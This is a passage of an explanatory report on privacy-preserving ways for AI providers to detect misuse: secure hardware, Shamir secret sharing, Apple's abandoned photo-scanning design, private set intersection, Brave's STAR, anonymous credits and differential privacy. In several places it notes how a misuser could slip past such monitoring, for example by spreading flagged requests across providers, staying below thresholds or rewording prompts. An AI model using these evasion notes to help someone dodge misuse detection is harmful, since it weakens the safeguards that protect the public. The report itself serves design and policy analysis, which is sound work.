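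Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers it was exploring improvements, but also gave them feedback on how feasible such an attack would be. In August 2026 it let outside researchers study Claude use through Clio, by then called Anthropic Insights, and published some of the summaries. An outside privacy audit had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider someone who both adds conversations and reads the results. The gap seems serious because the earlier audit of 5,000 conversations also did not test what a determined attacker could do. Annamalai and colleagues argue that such systems need formal privacy guarantees, which mathematical methods for hiding individual data can provide.

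### Processing inside secure hardware

Ordinary encryption protects text while a company stores or sends it, but a classifier normally needs the text in readable form. An administrator who controls the computer could copy the text while the classifier processes it. Confidential computing tries to prevent this with a processor that isolates the program and encrypts its memory using keys that never leave the chip.

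The customer also needs to know which program is running. In remote attestation, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version. It sends the key that decrypts the text only if the fingerprints match. The classifier can then process the requests, update the account's count and release an alert if the count passes the threshold, without staff seeing the text.

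In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such methods can give stronger guarantees than a company's policies alone. In its August announcement of Private Safety Processing, OpenAI did not say whether the system uses secure hardware, but it has since published a technical white paper.

Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a flaw. Researchers have extracted secrets from several designs of this kind. Users also have to trust the program, because attestation proves which program is running but not that it behaves well. An independent auditor could examine the code and publish the approved fingerprint. But every change to the classifier produces a new fingerprint, so the auditor would have to approve each update, which could delay an urgent fix for a new form of misuse.

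The alert also needs limits. An alert that can name one of ten categories and one of five severity levels has only 50 possible values, far too few to reveal a document. But if the provider could freely change what the classifier looks for, it could search customers' text for almost anything by repeatedly changing the categories. The customer should therefore be able to see every category and refuse a new one, though refusing might mean losing access to the model.

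Secure hardware also makes mistakes harder to investigate. If staff can't see why the classifier flagged an account, the user may have to reveal their text to appeal. Tetali lists appeals among the unsolved challenges, along with incidents, software updates and which parts of a system people have to trust.

### Thieves, insiders and discouraged researchers

The Cato Institute argues that a law requiring providers to monitor customers would create a target for thieves. Logs from thousands of companies could show which firms are testing which systems and where the weaknesses are, and a hacker or dishonest employee could steal them all. Cato also expects the logs to grow, because regulators might push providers towards keeping them for five years, as banks must do with their records.

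Monitoring doesn't require a large, central store of customers' text. A provider that deletes text after 30 days holds about one-sixtieth as much at any time as one that keeps it for five years. If customers store their own text, a thief has to break into each customer's systems separately. If the provider keeps only labels and counts, a thief could still learn that a company does a lot of security testing, but not which of its servers are vulnerable.

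These measures don't remove the danger. Thirty days of conversations from a large provider would be extremely valuable, and a thief who stayed inside its systems for a year could copy each month's conversations before the provider deleted them. A court order or a new law could also force the provider to stop deleting them.

Cato is also concerned that security researchers, academics and journalists will stop asking how attacks work if they know their questions are recorded for possible government review. Some may move to open-weight models. Anthropic's experience shows that retention can discourage legitimate customers. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company backed away from its rule after businesses objected, less than three months after introducing it. But those businesses were mainly worried about confidential data,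 not about looking suspicious. The security consultant mentioned earlier used an open-weight model because requests were blocked, not because they were stored. Logs plausibly discourage individual researchers too, but this evidence doesn't show how many.

The remaining objection is strongest for individuals, because the new protections are mainly for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans before it introduced the 30-day rule. Approval for OpenAI's Trusted Access programme does not automatically bring zero data retention, so an independent researcher who has proved her identity may have less privacy than a bank employee. Providers could at least give individuals the same limits on staff access and the same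 access logs that they offer large customers, since automated systems could still compare each person's requests over time.

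## Cryptographic methods for counting in private

A provider that promises not to read people's conversations can break its promise, and secure hardware can have flaws. Cryptography can sometimes offer a stronger guarantee by making a record mathematically impossible to read until a count reaches a set threshold. Many of these methods rely on secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979.

### Splitting a secret into shares

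Shamir's method turns a secret number into several shares. Anyone with enough shares can work out the secret, but anyone with even one too few learns nothing about it. It works because two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and so on for more complicated curves.

Suppose the secret is 42 and the threshold is three shares. The owner of the secret picks two random numbers, here 5 and 3, and forms

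f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x² (mod 97),

where "mod 97" means taking the remainder after dividing by 97. The first three shares are f(1) = 50, f(2) = 64 and f(3) = 84. Someone who has all three can calculate

3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42.

The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 come from a standard formula for the value at zero of a curve through known points. The multiplier for share i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other shares j, so for the first share it is 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3.

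Someone who has only the shares 50 and 64 can't narrow down the secret at all. If the third share were 52 instead of 84, the same calculation would give 10. Each of the 97 possible third shares gives a different secret, so all 97 secrets remain equally likely. A faster computer doesn't help, because the two shares contain no information about the secret.

To use this for monitoring, a system can encrypt an account's flagged material with a secret key and attach one share of that key to each flagged item. The provider can read the material only after the account has collected enough flags.

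### Apple's threshold of 30

In August 2021 Apple announced a system of this kind for finding known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. The user's phone would compare each photo with a database of known images before uploading it. It would use NeuralHash, which calculates a fingerprint that stays the same when someone resizes or crops a picture.

The phone would attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to every photo. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, Pinkas describes two layers of encryption. Apple's servers could open the outer layer only if the photo matched a known image. That layer would contain a share of the account's key and a small version of the photo encrypted with that key. With 30 matches, the servers would have enough shares to recover the key and decrypt the small versions of the matching photos, but no others.

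Apple could otherwise have counted the outer layers it had opened and learned that an account had, say, 12 matches. To prevent this, the phone would sometimes send a dummy voucher. The servers could not distinguish dummies from real matches until the account passed the threshold, so they could not count the matches below it. The phone could not determine which photos had matched.

After an account passed the threshold, Apple would check the matches again with a different fingerprinting method, and then its staff would review them. If the staff confirmed the matches, Apple would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

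Apple (2021) chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. It had compared NeuralHash's fingerprints for 100 million harmless photos with the database and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a much higher error rate of one in a million and treated every photo library as larger than the largest real one.

The Poisson formula used earlier shows how cautious this was. At one false match per million photos, a library of 100,000 photos would have 0.1 false matches on average, and a threshold of eight would meet the target. With a threshold of 30, a library would need more than five million photos before the chance of a false flag reached one in a trillion.

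### Objections and withdrawal

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the test photos resemble the ones people keep. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* objects that outsiders knew only that about 500,000 of the test photos were pornographic, and that NeuralHash might not treat all kinds of images alike. Apple found no false matches among those 500,000, but a test of that size can't rule out an error rate of six in a million, six times what Apple assumed. Even at that rate, a library would need almost a million photos to miss the target. Dependent errors seem a bigger problem, because someone who takes 40 nearly identical photos could get 40 false matches from a single mistake.

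Deliberate attacks are another source of dependent errors. Caudill (2021) criticised Apple for not mentioning any research into images crafted to produce false matches. An attacker could send such images to someone to get them into trouble. Apple's second fingerprint was meant to catch these images, but the blog Educated Guesswork notes that it would have to be secret, since an attacker who knew both methods might be able to fool both. The human reviewers would also see that the pictures were harmless.

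The most serious objection was that governments could make Apple search for other material, such as political images. Apple planned to use only fingerprints that child safety organisations in at least two countries had submitted independently, and it promised to refuse requests to add anything else. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on institutions, because the cryptography only limits when Apple can see an account's matches and doesn't restrict what goes into the database.

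The digital rights group EFF delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures against the plan. Apple postponed it in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) quotes a 2023 letter in which Apple's director of user privacy explained the decision to a child safety group. According to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), his reasons included new openings for data thieves, the potential for "bulk surveillance" and pressure to search other encrypted services.

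The dispute continued after Apple dropped the plan. In February 2026, West Virginia sued the company for allegedly allowing people to store and share abuse images on iCloud. The state says Apple filed 267 reports of such material in 2023, while Google filed 1.47 million (Maruf, 2026, *Apple allowed child sexual abuse materials on iCloud for years*). It also claims that NeuralHash was far inferior to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that other companies use. A federal judge sent the case back to state court, and Apple is appealing (Legal Newsline, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*).

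In July another federal judge dismissed a proposed class action by victims because federal law broadly shields online services from liability for their users' content. According to CNA's *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud*, she wrote that only lawmakers could fix the problem.

### Why text is harder than photos

NeuralHash only has to decide whether a picture matches one in a database of pictures that someone has already established are illegal. There is no such database of dangerous requests, because most dangerous requests are new. A classifier has to judge what a text means and how someone might use it, and two careful reviewers could disagree about either.

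Classifiers also make this kind of mistake with images. Apple announced a separate feature that would warn children about sexually explicit pictures, including new ones. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* objected that no filter had ever reliably separated pornography from medical pictures, art and swimsuit photos, and that such decisions usually need a person who can consider the context.

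The difference in error rates is large. If a classifier wrongly flags one request in 1,000, as in the earlier tutoring app example, a user who sends 20,000 requests will have 20 false flags on average. Meeting Apple's target of one in a trillion would then require a threshold of 60 flags, which a misuser who needs only 50 answers would never reach. That threshold assumes independent errors, but a virologist's false flags come in clusters, so it would have to be even higher.

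Apple's design also relied on the phone to make the shares. Whatever makes the shares has the whole curve and could reveal the secret at any time. An AI provider normally has to read a request to answer it, so if its ordinary servers also made the shares, users would have to trust the provider as much as before. The provider could instead run the classifier on the user's device, but customers who reach a model through their own software could switch it off. The shares would therefore have to come from secure hardware or an independent organisation.

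With that in place, issuing a new key every month would make the threshold monthly, since old shares would not fit the new curve. The method could also weight requests by severity, for example by giving a request for ransomware five shares and a request for a port scan one. It would mainly protect users from curious staff, thieves and courts, because nobody could read the flagged text of an account below the threshold.

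### Finding users in common

Two providers may want to know which users both have flagged without showing each other their full lists. They could exchange hashes of the users' phone numbers, but there are so few possible phone numbers that either provider could hash them all and match the results to the other's list. Private set intersection lets them find the users they have in common without this weakness. Apple's design used a version of it to compare photos with the database.

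A common method relies on the fact that raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order. Suppose both providers convert a user's phone number to 5 and calculate modulo 23. Provider A has the secret power 3 and provider B has 4. A calculates 5³, which leaves 10, and sends it to B, which raises 10 to the fourth power and gets 18. B calculates 5⁴, which leaves 4, and A cubes that and also gets 18. The results match, so the user is on both lists. For a user on only one list, the other company sees just a number it can't trace back to a person. (Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secret powers.)

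The method works only if both providers have the same identifier for a person, such as a verified phone number or passport number. A person who gives each provider a different email address will not match. A provider could also cheat by listing people it is merely curious about, and it would learn from any match that the other provider had flagged that person.

Comparing lists of flagged accounts also misses the person described earlier, who is on none of the lists because they make four flagged requests a month at each of four providers with thresholds of five. To catch this person, the providers would have to compare longer lists, such as everyone with at least three flagged requests, and reveal only people who appear on several.

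Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection*, developed a practical way to do this for internet addresses, to help universities find attackers who connect to many institutions within a short time. Each institution makes one share for every address in its logs, using a curve that depends on the address and a key the institutions have in common. A central computer then tries combinations of shares. If enough institutions saw the same address, their shares lie on the same curve and combining them gives zero. Otherwise the result is random. The institutions then learn which of their own addresses passed the threshold, and whoever runs the central computer learns only which institutions have an address in common.

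This took 170 seconds in a test on real network logs from 33 institutions, with up to 144,045 addresses each. The best earlier method would have needed days. But the Canadian programme that supplied the logs still collected them in readable form, so the private version was not yet in routine use. Arpaci and colleagues also assume that everyone follows the protocol and, in the simpler version, that the central computer does not collude with any institution.

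The calculation would be much smaller for AI providers, because there are few large ones. Suppose ordinary users average 0.2 flagged requests a month at each of four providers, and the system reveals anyone with three or more at three of them. Only about six in a billion innocent people who use all four would be revealed by chance. The person with four flagged requests at each provider would be found, and could avoid this only by dropping to two at some of them. But a security professional who works with several models would often be revealed too, so a match should lead to an inquiry.

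The providers would also need to know whom to contact about a match. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) describes a protocol that identifies which participants hold each revealed item. It has a fast version and a slower one that stays secure even if all but one of the participants collude.

### Counting people instead of requests

STAR, a system from the browser company Brave, reveals a piece of information only when enough people report it. For example, a software company might want to know which web pages crash its browser without learning which obscure page one person visited.

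Each user's software encrypts its report with a key that depends on the content, so everyone who reports the same page uses the same key. The software sends the encrypted report with one share of that key and a tag that is the same for identical reports. If the threshold is 100, the company can read a report once 100 people have sent it. A separate server helps create the keys without seeing the reports, so the company can't guess a likely page and calculate its key unless it works with that server's operator. *STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021) processed a million reports in about 20 seconds, and its software was already in large-scale use.

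STAR counts how many people report the same value, whereas a volume threshold counts how many risky requests one person makes. STAR is designed to keep unusual behaviour private, but that is the behaviour a provider wants to find. A lone misuser who asks 500 different questions about a pathogen would be the only person to report each of them, so STAR would hide all 500.

It might be more useful against large networks of accounts. In the larger Alibaba campaign described earlier, more than 3,500 accounts used the same prompt, which would pass a threshold of 1,000. But changing one word gives a report a different key, and the people running the accounts could stop their software from reporting. The provider's own servers would therefore have to produce the reports, which removes much of the privacy benefit.

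Fake accounts also weaken the protection for honest users. Someone who controls 99 accounts can send the same guess from all of them and wait to see whether one real user pushes the count to 100. Davidson and colleagues do not try to prevent this, because it affects every system of this kind. STAR also lets the company see how many reports are identical before it can read them.

### Credits that users hold themselves

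Another approach lets users keep the count in a form they can't alter. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes Anonymous Credit Tokens, a design that Cloudflare hopes will help websites limit traffic from AI agents without identifying the people behind them. A user gets a digital credential that contains a number of credits. With each request, the user's software proves that enough credits remain, without showing how many, and the server returns a new credential with fewer credits. The server can't tell which requests came from the same person.

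An AI provider could presumably build a volume threshold from this. Everyone might start the month with 100 credits, with ordinary requests using none and flagged requests using 20 each. After five flagged requests, a user would have to identify themselves and explain their work to get more credits. The provider would know nothing about users who stayed below the threshold, not even their counts.

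Such an inquiry would have little evidence to use, because the provider could not link the user to their earlier requests. A misuser could also stop after the fifth answer. The system would work better as a cap on requests than as a way to catch misusers, and it would fail if people could easily get a second credential. The user also has to wait for each new credential before making the next request, which would slow down agents that work in parallel. A related design, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, allows parallel requests. In October 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, was still in the early stages of work on both designs.

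In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin propose a version for paying for AI models anonymously, using Shamir's method with a threshold of two. Each request uses up a numbered ticket and reveals one point on a straight line that hides the user's secret key. Suppose the key is 42 and the line is 42 + 5x (mod 97). An honest user reveals only the point 47 at x = 1, which leaves the key unknown. If the user spends the same ticket again and reveals 52 at x = 2, anyone can calculate the key, 2 × 47 − 52 = 42, and claim the user's deposit.

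That penalty applies only to cheating on payment. For misuse, such as asking for help with a weapon, Crapis and Buterin add another deposit, which the provider can destroy but not keep, so it gains nothing from a false accusation. Losing the deposit might deter someone who is merely curious, but a person planning an attack could treat it as an expense. The user stays anonymous even after the deposit is destroyed, so the provider could not identify them to the police.

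Anonymity may also be weaker than it looks. An engineer who used to work at the AI company Hugging Face pointed out in a reply to the proposal that the length and timing of answers could link requests from the same person. According to another reply, the prompts themselves would eventually identify anyone who used the service for long. A supporter of the idea did not expect OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to adopt it soon, but hoped that smaller companies that sell privacy would do so first.

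### Statistics that protect individuals

A regulator may only need to know how many accounts a provider flagged, but even that total can reveal information about an individual. If a provider reports 14 flagged accounts at a university in March and 15 in April, and only one new researcher joined in between, people may infer that the new researcher was flagged.

Differential privacy adds random noise to the statistics so that nobody can learn much about any one person from them. Let x and x′ be two sets of records that differ by one account, and let M be the method that produces the published number. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

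Pr[M(x) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in E].

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.5, any result is at most e^0.5 (about 1.65) times as likely with a particular account in the data as without it.

For a count of accounts, the provider can achieve this by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. The scale of the noise has to be 1/ε, which is 2 in this case. Its standard deviation is √2 × 2, or about 2.8, and 95% of the time it changes the count by less than 6. A regulator would hardly notice a change this small in a total of 10,090 flagged accounts, or even 190. But if a provider flagged two accounts for biological weapons, the published number could easily be zero or five, so rare categories need a longer reporting period or a weaker guarantee.

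The scale of the noise also depends on how much one account can change the total. One account adds at most one to a count of flagged accounts, but it might add thousands to a count of flagged requests. Even if the provider counted at most 50 requests from each account, the noise would need a scale of 100, which is a standard deviation of about 141. Repeated reports also weaken the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. Someone the provider flags every month for a year has a total ε of 6 instead of 0.5, which raises e^ε from about 1.6 to about 400.

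Google researchers have applied the same idea to summaries of what people discuss with chatbots, partly because Anthropic's Clio offers no formal privacy guarantee. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) groups similar conversations, adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups whose noisy count is too small. It then chooses common keywords from a fixed list, again with noise. A language model writes each summary from these keywords alone, so it can't repeat a private detail from a conversation.

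However, their guarantee protects one conversation at a time. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that a person with 300 conversations could affect several groups. Protecting that person would require a cap on how much each user contributes.

### Why anonymous statistics can't start an inquiry

Suppose an investigator asks whether one account is above the threshold. The true count is either zero or one. With noise of scale 2, someone who guesses "yes" whenever the published number is above 0.5 will be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

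In the earlier example with a base rate of one in 10,000, a published statistic with ε = 0.5 could raise the odds that a given account belongs to an attacker to at most 1.65 in 10,000. The finer volume threshold raised those odds to nearly one to one. An increase that large would require an ε of about 9, since e^9.2 is roughly 10,000, and a guarantee that weak would protect hardly anyone.

A better algorithm cannot remove this conflict, because differential privacy guarantees that the output will be almost the same whether or not a given person is in the data, while an inquiry needs an output that one person can change a lot. A provider therefore needs exact counts internally to find misusers and can add noise only to what it publishes. The noise protects users' privacy from the regulator and the public but not from the provider.

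### Costs and use so far

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Main cost or weakness | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold secret sharing | Flagged material on accounts below the threshold | The provider, its staff and thieves | Needs a trusted way to make the shares | Apple dropped its system before launch |
| Private set intersection | Users who are not on enough lists | Other providers | Needs the same identifier everywhere | Arpaci and colleagues tested a version on network logs |
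| STAR | Values that few people report | The company collecting reports | Hides lone misusers, and fake accounts can defeat it | Data about software use |
| Anonymous credits | Who made each request | The provider | Leaves little evidence for an inquiry | Draft standards and demonstrations |
| Differential privacy | Whether any one account is in the statistics | Regulators and the public | Makes small counts unreliable | Research on summaries of chatbot use |

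No AI provider appears to use any of these methods to monitor misuse. Computing time no longer explains this, since the slowest result above took under three minutes. A more likely reason is that providers already have their users' text and counts, so hiding them would take away something useful and require a partner or special hardware. Apple's experience may also deter companies, because Apple worked hard to protect privacy and still faced a public campaign against it.

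Differential privacy for published statistics would be the easiest to adopt. It needs only a few lines of code and a choice of ε, and it doesn't limit what reviewers can see. Private set intersection would take more work, but it could close a gap between providers if their lawyers allow it. Secret sharing makes the most sense for a provider that has already moved its classifiers into secure hardware. The software there could make the shares and delete the key before any employee had access to it.
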